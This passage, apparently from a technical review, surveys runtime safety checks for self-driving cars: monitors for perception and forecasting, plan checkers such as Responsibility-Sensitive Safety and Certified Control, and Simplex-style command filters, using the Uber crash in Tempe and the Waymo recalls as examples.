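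Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. Uber reported that the software detected the woman and classified her as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but the September 2018 version also contained other changes. The software classified her correctly in the replay, so the test also provides little evidence of how well it would handle an object whose class keeps changing.

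Tracking doesn't have to depend on class. *Data collection from highways* (2026), a paper on counting vehicles from roadside video, points out that the part of a tracker that links detections over time works the same way whatever produced them. It therefore pairs a tracker with a simple motion detector that needs no training data. Tracking is easier from a fixed roadside camera than from a moving car, however. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-tracklet Tracking for Generic Targets with Adaptive Detection Clustering*, list the usual difficulties with unfamiliar kinds of object, including low-confidence detections and long periods out of view. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025), a review, adds that such tracking still depends heavily on a good first detection. In Tempe the sensors had already overcome these difficulties, since the system went on tracking the woman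 until the crash, but it didn't use her earlier positions after each change of class.

Knowing an object's class can still improve tracking. Many trackers rely on a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its current motion and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Engineers specify how much objects may depart from the predicted motion and how noisy the measurements are, and most use the same values for every class. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) gave each class its own values. This substantially reduced identity switches, in which the tracker confuses one object with another. But such a tracker will use the wrong values whenever the class is wrong, so it needs a sensible fallback for objects whose class is uncertain.

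Osterburg and colleagues also found that standard Kalman trackers were severely overconfident, meaning that the trackers' errors were larger than their uncertainty estimates allowed for. A safety check that used those estimates to decide how much room to leave around a pedestrian would leave too little.

A changing class can also serve as a warning. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash as an example and turns the lesson into a rule that software can test. The system must give each new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A looser version requires the correct class in at least four of every five frames. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built *PerceMon*, a tool that tests rules of this type while the perception system is running, and connected it to a driving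 simulator.

Without correct labels, a monitor on the road can test only whether a class is stable, not whether it is right. That would have been enough in Tempe, where the strict rule would have raised an alarm no later than 3.8 seconds before impact, with the SUV more than 70 metres away. Deciding how to respond to the alarm is harder. Software probably reclassifies distant objects all the time without any danger, so braking at every change would be unbearable. A milder response would be to stop using the class in the forecast and rely on the object's motion until the class settles.

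### Allowing unknown objects to move

Uber's software predicted that an object it could not identify would stay where it was. The safer default is to allow for it moving, because it might be a person.

The cautious alternative is to allow for everywhere the object could go before the car can stop, as Perception Simplex does. The car in the earlier pedestrian example, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs about 39 metres and 3.4 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 5 metres, more than the width of the lanes in Tempe. An unknown object in the next lane could therefore move in front of the car before the car stops. The car can continue at first after detecting the object, but it has to start braking before the object is within 39 metres, unless newer sensor data provides evidence that continuing is safe.

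Unfortunately, the same rule applies to a traffic cone, a dustbin or a parked motorcycle. In simulation, Perception Simplex usually stopped the vehicle even for an obstacle in the next lane.

Using measured motion can reduce the number of false vetoes. The check could assume a lower speed for an object that has not moved for two seconds, and keep the larger allowance for one moving sideways towards the car's lane. It would have kept the larger allowance for the woman in Tempe, who was already walking. This works less well for someone standing at the kerb, who has no sideways motion until the first step. The object's class is useful in that case, because a person waiting at the kerb should be given more room than a dustbin.

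### Comparing forecasts with what happens

A safety check can test a forecast by comparing it with where the object is moments later. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's software forecast that the woman would travel along the left lane. A person walking across the lane at 1.5 metres per second would be 0.75 metres to the side of that path after half a second, when the SUV was still more than 60 metres from the point of impact. But the software replaced its forecast each time it changed the woman's classification, so the check would have to store the old forecasts itself to compare them with her later positions.

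Published monitors mostly address the broader problem of recognising when the whole prediction module has become unreliable. In snow, for instance, other drivers may behave differently from those in the training data, and forecasts can become much less accurate while still looking plausible. Guo and Su (2026) track forecast errors over time, such as the average distance between a nearby vehicle's predicted and actual positions, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*.

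A simple threshold on this error doesn't work well, because errors rise and fall in normal traffic. Guo and Su found that they alternate between a low-error state in routine driving and a high-error state in complicated situations. On highways the errors stayed in one state for longer, while in busy urban scenes they switched at most time steps. An earlier method, in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), estimates the current state and applies a separate threshold to each one. The newer monitor also takes the pattern of switching into account:

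1. It pairs each error with the one before it, so that the data show how errors follow one another as well as how large they are.
2. It collects the pairs in blocks of 50 time steps and calculates a distance D between the block's distribution and the distribution from normal driving.
3. It adds up the distances that exceed a small allowance ζ (zeta), using the rule W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ).
4. It raises an alarm when the running total W passes a threshold.

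In normal driving, D is usually about as large as ζ or smaller, so W stays near zero. A lasting change makes D exceed ζ in block after block, and W climbs. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Guo and Su prove a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm that grows exponentially with the threshold, while their upper bound on the delay grows only linearly. Raising the threshold can therefore greatly reduce false alarms while adding only a modest delay, if the model of normal errors is right.

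They tested the monitor on recorded traffic after shifting road users' paths by about half a metre on average, and at most one metre. The shifts stood in for events such as snow or an emergency vehicle cutting in, and raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres.

| Recorded traffic | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Same, for the next-best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US highways | 0.93 | 24% | 36% |
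| Boston and Singapore | 0.89 | 31% | 43% |
| Dense traffic in Beijing | 0.84 | 39% | 51% |

The monitor was the best of the six, but it did worst in crowded streets, where forecasts matter most to pedestrians. Its false-alarm rate of 24% to 39% is also far too high for a check that brakes the car, though it would be more tolerable if an alarm only made the car drive more slowly or leave larger gaps. The results also call for caution because the shifts were artificial, and real snow does much more than change a vehicle's position by half a metre.

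The method's speed is also a problem. Guo and Su report average delays of about 17 time steps, which would be 1.7 seconds at ten steps a second. This average is hard to reconcile with a monitor that decides only at the end of each 50-step block, unless the blocks in the test overlapped. At ten steps a second, a full block would take five seconds, nearly all the time between the first radar detection in Tempe and the impact. The method is much better suited to detecting a lasting change in driving conditions than the software's misjudgment of a single pedestrian.

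### Unusual scenes

Sometimes a system classifies each object correctly but misinterprets what the objects mean together. For example, a car may detect every cone and sign at a closed motorway entrance and still drive in. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software reportedly could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. The problem persisted in November, when Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important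 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

One form of novelty detection uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary driving images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the scene is unusual. But cones, signs and police officers are familiar objects, and the novelty detectors that Zimmermann and colleagues tested did little better than chance at recognizing when an object detector had failed in an everyday scene.

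Another option is to check the scene against written rules. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions monitors that check driving rules using a scene graph, a record of the objects in a scene and the relations between them. For example, a rule could be that a row of cones across a lane closes it. Written rules are easier to inspect than a learned novelty score, but they cover only situations that an engineer has written a rule for, and this one would fail if the detector missed the cones.

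Scores for scene-level monitors can also be misleading. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that use a driving network's internal activity to predict its mistakes. In one comparison, a monitor that used only the car's own motion, its planned path and the driving command scored 0.924, and adding the internal activity gave 0.917. In another test, monitors had to predict when the network would disagree with a human driver about the car's heading. Such disagreements are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor could score well mainly by recognising turns, and the driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795.

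### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage*, from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, describes a design that combines a function monitor, an anomaly monitor and a remote operator. The function monitor compares the object lists of different neural networks.

The function monitor first calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It ignores objects outside this zone, because networks with different sensors constantly produce different results for distant objects that pose no immediate danger. For each object inside the zone, it compares the class, distance and dimensions that the networks output, and raises a safety flag if the differences exceed limits set by a hazard analysis. The full design has several networks, and a voting component excludes any network whose output differs from the majority's.

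The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to detect unfamiliar objects and familiar ones behaving strangely, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie. When it detects one, the car is supposed to switch from its neural networks to a simpler method that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. Both monitors also save the sensor data, which engineers can use to retrain the networks.

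The Clausthal researchers tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network gave it no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was the sensible choice because the test car had only two networks, so there was no majority to follow.

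In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. On the second run, the network recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised a flag or triggered an emergency stop. This is the intended behaviour, but it shows that retraining can remove a safety stop before anyone has shown that the normal system will replace it. The planner must now stop the car for the person, and the researchers do not report testing whether it does.

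These demonstrations produced no detection rates, false-alarm rates or response times. The researchers also did not test the switch to the simpler perception method. That method might work poorly in the case that triggered the alarm, since a person lying flat doesn't look much like an upright cylinder.

It is also uncertain whether the function monitor would have helped in Tempe. The radar and lidar classified the woman differently more than five seconds before impact, but she was then well to the left of the SUV. The safe zone follows the car's direction of travel, and the researchers give objects in adjacent lanes as an example of what it should exclude. If it had excluded her until she reached the SUV's lane, the comparison would have begun about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for the SUV to stop with a 0.3-second delay.

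The remote operator has even less time. From a control centre, this person can view the camera and lidar data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the vehicle or send someone to help. These options are useful when a car has stopped in front of something it cannot classify. In Tempe, however, even the operator sitting in the car looked up only about a second before the crash.

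## Checking the planned path before it is carried out

The planner may choose a dangerous path even when perception and interpretation are right, and only a check after planning can catch that. A plan checker receives the planner's proposed positions and speeds for the next few seconds, the car's current speed, a map and, usually, the same list of objects the planner used.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, list what such checkers commonly test. The main tests are:

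- **Collision.** The checker steps through the plan, perhaps a tenth of a second at a time, and looks for any overlap between the area the car would cover and the areas other road users may cover at that moment.
- **Road boundary.** The whole car, including its corners, has to stay on the road.
- **Safe stop.** The car must still be able to brake to a halt in clear space if the next plan turns out to be bad.

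The last test guards against an unsafe commitment. A three-second plan can be free of collisions and still end with the car at full speed just behind a stationary lorry. The car in the earlier pedestrian example, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs about 39 metres to stop. If its checker runs ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres before the next check, so the checker should approve the plan only if about 41 metres are clear.

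Most checkers either approve or reject a path. If the checker rejects one, the car can try another candidate or carry out the last stopping path that the checker approved. Autoware's safety gate would filter a list of candidates this way, and Waymo's cars have an onboard validation layer that checks the paths their learned model generates.

### A rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known rules for checking a planned path, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they thought test driving was hopeless for proving that a car is safe. To support a claim of one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software.

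RSS turns five common-sense driving rules into formulas. A car should not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

The first rule sets a minimum following distance. In the worst case it considers, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes fairly gently. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second:

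1. The rear car takes ρ (rho) = 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during that time. It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then brakes at bmin = 4 m/s², the least braking that the rule demands of it, and covers another 55.1 metres before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at bmax = 8 m/s², the hardest braking that the rule assumes, and stops in 25 metres.
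4. The gap has to make up the difference, which is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

With vr for the rear car's speed and vf for the front car's, the general formula is

d = vr·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (vr + ρa)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

and a negative result counts as zero. At 20 metres per second, 40.4 metres is a gap of about two seconds, so the rule comes out close to what many human drivers learn. The assumed braking rates matter a great deal, however. If the rear car could count on braking at 8 m/s² as well, d would drop to 12.8 metres.

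When the gap falls below d, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may keep accelerating at up to a during the response time, then must brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again. This prevents a collision, by the definition of d. The car either returns to a safe gap or stops, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this induction to extend the proof to an entire drive.

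The checker therefore needs only the current distances and speeds and does not have to simulate the distant future. It can also consider other vehicles one at a time. Each vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the checker applies the lowest one. Control barrier functions use a related idea to limit individual commands later in the chain.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. It assumes that two cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct themselves, and it requires a small gap to remain between them. A situation is dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distances are too short, a definition that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses. An RSS checker can therefore let a car pass a stationary vehicle in the next lane, but it needs the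 positions of the lanes to do so. Perception Simplex usually braked to a halt in this situation.

### Errors that the checker inherits

The formula depends on accurate speeds and distances. Suppose perception reports the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is actually 20. The calculated minimum gap falls from 40.4 to about 35.1 metres, and the checker approves a plan that follows more than 5 metres too closely. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows for, the rear car can follow the proper response exactly and still hit it at about 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h).

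If the detector makes a worse error and misses the front car altogether, the checker has no distance to put into the formula. In Tempe, Uber's software kept discarding the woman's earlier positions. An RSS checker that relied on the same records would often have received data showing a stationary object in the next lane, and might well have approved the plan to drive past.

A checker can handle smaller errors by assuming the worst state that fits the report. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes all the states that could have produced what perception reported and acts on the riskiest. If speed reports can be wrong by up to 2 metres per second, a report of 22 could mean a true speed of 20, so the checker would use 20 and require the full 40.4 metres.

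Allowing for perception errors makes the required gap larger even when perception is right. If perception correctly reported 20 metres per second, the checker would still assume 18 and require 45.1 metres. The paper's safety theorem also assumes that perception stays within the stated error bounds, and nobody can be sure of that for a neural network. Still, a few metres of extra space seems worthwhile to protect against ordinary measurement errors.

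### Criticism of the model

Even perfect perception doesn't reveal how hard the car in front can brake or how slippery the next 50 metres of road are. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how these unknowns affect RSS. Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, and Intel paid for the research, so the criticism comes from people who wanted the model to succeed.

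Koopman and colleagues first found that the formula can miss a collision partway through braking. It compares only where the two cars would come to rest, and a rear car with much better brakes could have a calculated stopping point behind the front car's even though the two would already have collided. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second comes up behind one at 20, takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time. The rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 3. The original formula gives a minimum gap of 4.6 metres, but the rear car closes 5.4 metres before it starts to brake. Their corrected formula gives 18.6 metres.

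The original proof was sound under its assumption that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, and a programmer can easily add the missing case. It is harder to account for slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes, all of which can reduce the available braking. If the rear car can brake at no more than 4 m/s² on the flat, a 10% downhill slope raises the required gap in the earlier example from 40.4 to about 55 metres.

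Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) under a range of conditions. Braking is in units of g, or 9.8 m/s²:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1g | Up to 0.3g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0g | 0.7 to 1.0g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4g | 0.7 to 1.0g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1g | 0.7 to 1.0g | 695.3 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1g | Over 1g | 727.2 m |

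The last two rows describe a rear car on ice behind a front car that has better grip. No one will accept a car that leaves 700 metres on a dry summer day as a precaution, but leaving only 40 metres is unsafe on ice.

Koopman and colleagues address this by dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry flat road or icy hill, and proving safety within each one using its own worst case. The car then has to work out which set it is in. A temperature near freezing could make it switch to the icy set before a bridge, and a ball rolling into the street could make it expect a child. The proofs still hold, but the uncertainty moves to the choice of set, as Koopman and colleagues acknowledge. If a car mistakes black ice for wet tarmac, it will rely on a proof that doesn't apply to the road it is on. They leave how to make that choice to future work.

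Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted from the start that the braking limits were a compromise, and they wanted regulators to set them. If the rule assumed no limit on how hard the front car could brake, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and the gap in the 20 m/s example would grow to 65.4 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues similarly that a car that always allowed for the brakes of a racing car would be safe but not very useful, and would annoy the drivers behind it.

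This is a reasonable defence, because human drivers make the same kind of assumption, but it narrows the guarantee. Under RSS, a car will not cause a crash while the model's assumptions hold. Guaranteeing no crashes at all requires every road user to comply. The same three researchers repeat this point in *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts the model to assist human drivers.

Other critics objected to the emphasis on responsibility, and some suspected that Mobileye had designed RSS to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that the model never permits a car to cause a collision, even when it has the right of way. Under RSS, a car with a green light is at fault if it hits a vehicle that has run a red light and is blocking the junction. The model also allows a car to break a traffic law to avoid a crash, for example by crossing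 a solid line. Shashua challenged critics to find an accident where RSS and common sense disagree about blame, and reported finding none among 37 types of crash that cover 99.4% of the six million crashes in a US government study.

That is good evidence that the rules assign blame sensibly, though Mobileye did the analysis itself. It is weaker evidence of how many crashes a car using the rules would avoid. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) also points out that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver helps other people by departing from the proper response. One possible case is a driver who speeds up to escape a skidding lorry behind, although the car in front is already too close.

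*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also criticises a lack of rigour, arguing that Mobileye wrote the physics as equations but did not put the rules themselves into formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fills this gap with a model of the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and a proof that cars obeying those rules do not collide. The proof still takes the braking limits as given.

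### Agreeing on what to assume

Someone has to decide which behaviour by other people a car should allow for. IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), a presentation from the engineering standards body, gives the example of people who might jump sideways into the road at any moment. A developer can plan for that possibility, or only for behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable from experience.

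The IEEE 2846 standard, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of traffic scenarios. It doesn't require RSS or any other particular model. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values.

The standard makes it harder for a company to pick convenient assumptions without anyone noticing, but it does not address the inherited errors. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group's 2025 amendment keeps both exclusions. A developer could therefore comply fully and still have a checker that approves a path through an undetected pedestrian.

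### Testing a plan against every possible movement

Reachable-set checking applies the same caution as Perception Simplex to the whole plan. The checker calculates every position that each road user could physically reach at each moment, and passes the plan only if the car stays out of all of them. The result holds even if a cyclist makes an unexpected manoeuvre, provided the cyclist is on the object list and the assumed limits on speed and acceleration are right.

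These areas grow quickly. A car that can brake, accelerate or swerve at up to 8 m/s² could be 4 metres from its expected position after one second, 16 metres after two and 36 metres after three. Two cars side by side on a motorway may have about 1.6 metres between them, and a swerve at that rate would close the gap in roughly 0.6 seconds. When a car has others close ahead, behind and on both sides, no plan avoids every area they could reach. Braking doesn't help, because the car behind could still run into it.

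Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same arrangement of cars to show that absolute safety is impossible, and note that a car could avoid being in that position only by staying in the car park. In dense traffic, a strict reachable-set checker would reject every plan, including the emergency stop.

The usual solution is to leave some movements out of the calculation. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), Althoff and colleagues exclude behaviour that would make the other party solely responsible for a crash. The checker can then ignore the possibility of a neighbouring vehicle swerving straight into the car. This makes driving possible again, but it brings back the kind of assumption that RSS makes.

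According to the same paper, the resulting guarantee covers the next one or two seconds. The car in the pedestrian example takes 3.4 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. A checker that looked only two seconds ahead could therefore approve a plan that left the car unable to stop safely, so it also needs the safe-stop test.

### Making the planner supply the evidence

All these methods need a list of objects. A checker can use the main system's list and inherit its errors, or it can run its own perception. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a checker with its own perception can meet at most two of three goals: being simple enough to prove correct, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions across a wide range of conditions.

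Snow makes it hard to check a planned path with simple software. Lidar beams bounce off snowflakes, so a scan of an empty road contains many nearby points. A simple checker might brake if more than 10% of the points were close, but it would then miss a motorcycle that covered less than 10% of the view. With a lower threshold, it would detect the motorcycle but also brake for snow. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could solve the problem, but it would be much harder to verify.

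Jackson's team, from MIT and Toyota Research Institute, moved the difficult work back to the main system. The planner must give the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings selected to show that it is safe. The checker only tests whether this evidence is good enough. The design uses the fact that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

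In the lidar version, the certificate supports the claim that the lane is clear for the car's stopping distance. A lidar point is useful evidence because the beam must have travelled to it without hitting anything on the way. The planner removes the points it believes are snow and submits the rest in rows. The checker then tests three properties:

- **Distance.** Every point lies at or beyond the stopping distance.
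- **Spread.** The points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from the bottom of the required area to the top.
- **Density.** No gap between neighbouring points or rows exceeds a set limit.

Suppose the stopping distance is 39 metres and the limits allow gaps between beams of 0.2 metres across and 0.5 metres up and down. A box 0.6 metres wide and 0.7 metres high stands in the lane 30 metres ahead. The box is too big to fit between the beams, so at least one beam must hit it and return points at 30 metres. If the planner includes those points, the plan fails the distance test. If the planner mistakes the box for snow and leaves them out, the resulting hole makes the plan fail the density test, so the checker vetoes the plan in both cases.

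Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with falling confetti as snow. The checker accepted certificates when there was enough room ahead. The researchers then altered the planner so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the checker rejected its certificates. These tests show that the idea works in principle, but the researchers report no error rates, and laboratory conditions with confetti are very different from a snowstorm at motorway speed.

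The checker had 32 lines of code and the planner's side had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio overstates how elaborate the planner's side was. But verifying that side would have to cover the libraries too, and a real driving system is vastly larger. The team proved by hand that the 32 lines meet their specification. They also proved that an accepted certificate cannot miss an obstacle above the size limits, and checked the central step by computer for rows of up to about 100 points.

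### What a small checker cannot verify

The proof concerns only the size of a gap in the points, so the checker, like Perception Simplex, treats a paper bag and a fallen rock of the same size alike. A tall, very thin object might fit between two points. As with Depth Clustering, a low obstacle is easier to miss the farther away it is.

The certificate also describes a single moment. It can show that the lane is empty now, but not that a pedestrian on the kerb will stay there. In the Tempe crash, a certificate covering only the SUV's lane could have passed the check until the woman entered that lane, when the SUV was already too close to stop. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS-style rules to certificates, such as rules for crossing traffic. The checker would then need evidence of how other road users are moving, which is harder to supply than evidence of empty space.

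The checker also cannot tell whether the readings are genuine unless the sensor signs them cryptographically. The team did not build signing into the lidar system, so a faulty planner could in principle have submitted points that the lidar never measured. They did time a simple scheme with a shared secret, which signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. That is fast enough, so this weakness looks fixable.

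The lidar checker cannot verify the position of the lane, so the researchers built a second certificate for that. The planner submits a camera image with the lane lines it has found. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match bright or sharp edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several lane errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when traffic hid them or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3.6 metres.

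A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and parallel lines in an image may not be on the road. A third certificate therefore adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. The checker correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform that looked like a lane line to the camera. However, the planner also calculates where the ground is, and the checker accepts that calculation without proof. Evidence about lanes is also weaker than evidence about obstacles, because a lane is a social convention that lidar cannot measure directly.

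Certified Control also adds a source of false vetoes. If a bug prevents the planner from producing a good certificate, the checker stops the car even on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they concede that this is less attractive where stopping is dangerous.

### Safe for now, but heading for trouble

A car can pass all of these tests and still get into a situation it cannot leave safely. For example, an electric car with enough charge for 20 kilometres might join a motorway whose next exit is 30 kilometres away. Each few-second segment of its plan is safe, but the car eventually runs out of charge and stops in live traffic. The Waymo robotaxis that drove past ramp-closure signs had a similar problem, since a closed ramp can be free of obstacles.

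Tsai and Hariri built a checker for such cases. It takes into account the places the car must visit, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel. Before the car acts on a high-level command, such as a change of lane or speed, the checker predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if any predicted step brings the car too close to a collision or the road edge, or makes the mission impossible to complete. After a rejection, the car slows down and follows its lane.

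The mission-level checker was tested in a simple highway simulator with deliberately faulty commands, which made cars skip required stops, enter forbidden areas or waste fuel. Each method was tested in 108 runs. Without a checker, cars completed 44% of their missions. With three checkers that tested only driving safety, they completed between 40% and 48%, and those checkers detected none of the mission faults. With the mission-level checker, cars completed 73% of their missions, and the share of runs that entered a forbidden area fell from 31% to 15%. In a smaller trial with a learned driving policy, success rose from 28% to 75%.

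Predicting more steps ahead helped up to a point. A checker that predicted one step reached 52% success and used the fallback about 17 times per run. Predicting four steps raised success to 72% and cut fallback use to about five times per run. On runs without faults, the checker rejected 1% to 11% of good commands. This rate showed no clear pattern as the number of steps changed, but the sample was probably too small to show one.

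In all 30 runs that still failed, the checker had already triggered the fallback. Twenty-four involved a failure of basic driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Nine also involved late or missed detection of the mission fault, but Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the fallback. It could only slow the car and keep it in its lane, so the car had no good alternative in heavy traffic once the checker rejected the bad command.

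## Checking commands just before the motors and brakes

A car can still do something dangerous after a plan checker has approved its path. The controller may follow the path badly, or a software fault may turn a request to brake into a request to accelerate. The last component that can catch such errors sits just before the motors, steering or brakes and tests each command sent to them.

The same command can be harmless on an empty road and disastrous in front of a wall, so the check must determine whether the machine could still reach a safe state after carrying it out.

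### Simplex

Bansal and colleagues trace this kind of check to Simplex, which one of them, Lui Sha, devised for control systems. A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The simple one is slower or clumsier, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A verified decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, pairs a traditional path-following controller with one that learns by trial and error.

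The simple controller is useful only if it takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines "in time" using two sets of states. In an admissible state, the machine satisfies every safety limit. In a recoverable state, it also satisfies every limit, and the simple controller can keep it in recoverable states from then on.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 7 m/s². If the brakes act instantly, the car needs 28.6 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at full speed 25 metres from the wall, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. The unsafe commitment happened 3.6 metres earlier, when the car passed the last point at which braking could have stopped it in time.

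The decision module has to switch before the car leaves the recoverable set, and it has to allow for the time between its own checks:

1. It runs every 0.1 seconds and assumes that the complex controller will do the worst it can until the next check. Here that means accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. The car would then cover 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second.
3. Stopping from that speed takes about 29 metres.
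4. If the wall is less than about 31 metres away, the module must switch now.

The module depends only on the range of commands the complex controller can issue, not on how the controller works. A developer can therefore replace the controller with an untested neural network, and the guarantee still holds.

Calculating the recoverable set is the hard part. For a car and a wall it takes one line of arithmetic, but a drone has many more variables, so engineers often have to use a smaller set that they can calculate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one method, which uses an ellipsoid inside the true set. A smaller set is still safe, but the simple controller takes over more often than necessary. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some newer designs reduce these unnecessary takeovers by giving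 the module several fallback controllers instead of one.

### Handing control back

A Simplex system that never returned control would spend the rest of its working life in its clumsy mode after one scare. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, found that most earlier designs specified only the switch to the simple controller. SOTER, their framework for programming drones and other robots, has a rule for both directions. The module runs every Δ (delta) seconds, and the safe set is one in which the simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely:

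- **Taking control.** If any sequence of commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ, the simple controller takes over.
- **Returning control.** Once the machine is far enough inside the safe set that no sequence of commands could take it out within 2Δ, the complex controller may resume.

The rule checks two periods ahead because the simple controller might not run until a full period after the switch. In the car example, this raises the switching distance from about 31 to about 34 metres.

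The safety proof works by induction, like Mobileye's proof for following distances. At each check, either the simple controller is in charge and keeps the machine in the safe set, or no possible command could take the machine out of it before the next check. In both cases, the machine is still in the safe set at the next check.

The return rule can make the ride unpleasant. Suppose the planner has not detected the wall. The simple controller brakes, the car slows to 15 metres per second, and its stopping distance falls to 16 metres. The car is then well inside the safe set, so the planner regains control and accelerates again. The car would lurch towards the wall without ever hitting it. A stricter return condition reduces the lurching but leaves the car under the clumsy simple controller for longer. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of return condition to the programmer.

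Bansal and colleagues' newer design is meant to avoid the takeover where possible. When an action fails the check, the checker sends the violated limits back to the main system and requests another action. It overrides the main system only if the new action fails too. This should prevent some unnecessary stops, but a check on commands often leaves very little time for a second attempt.

### Control barrier functions

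Simplex replaces the complex controller's command. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as safety requires, so the machine slows gently when there is plenty of room and brakes hard when there is little.

The designer chooses a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each command must then satisfy

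dh/dt ≥ −αh

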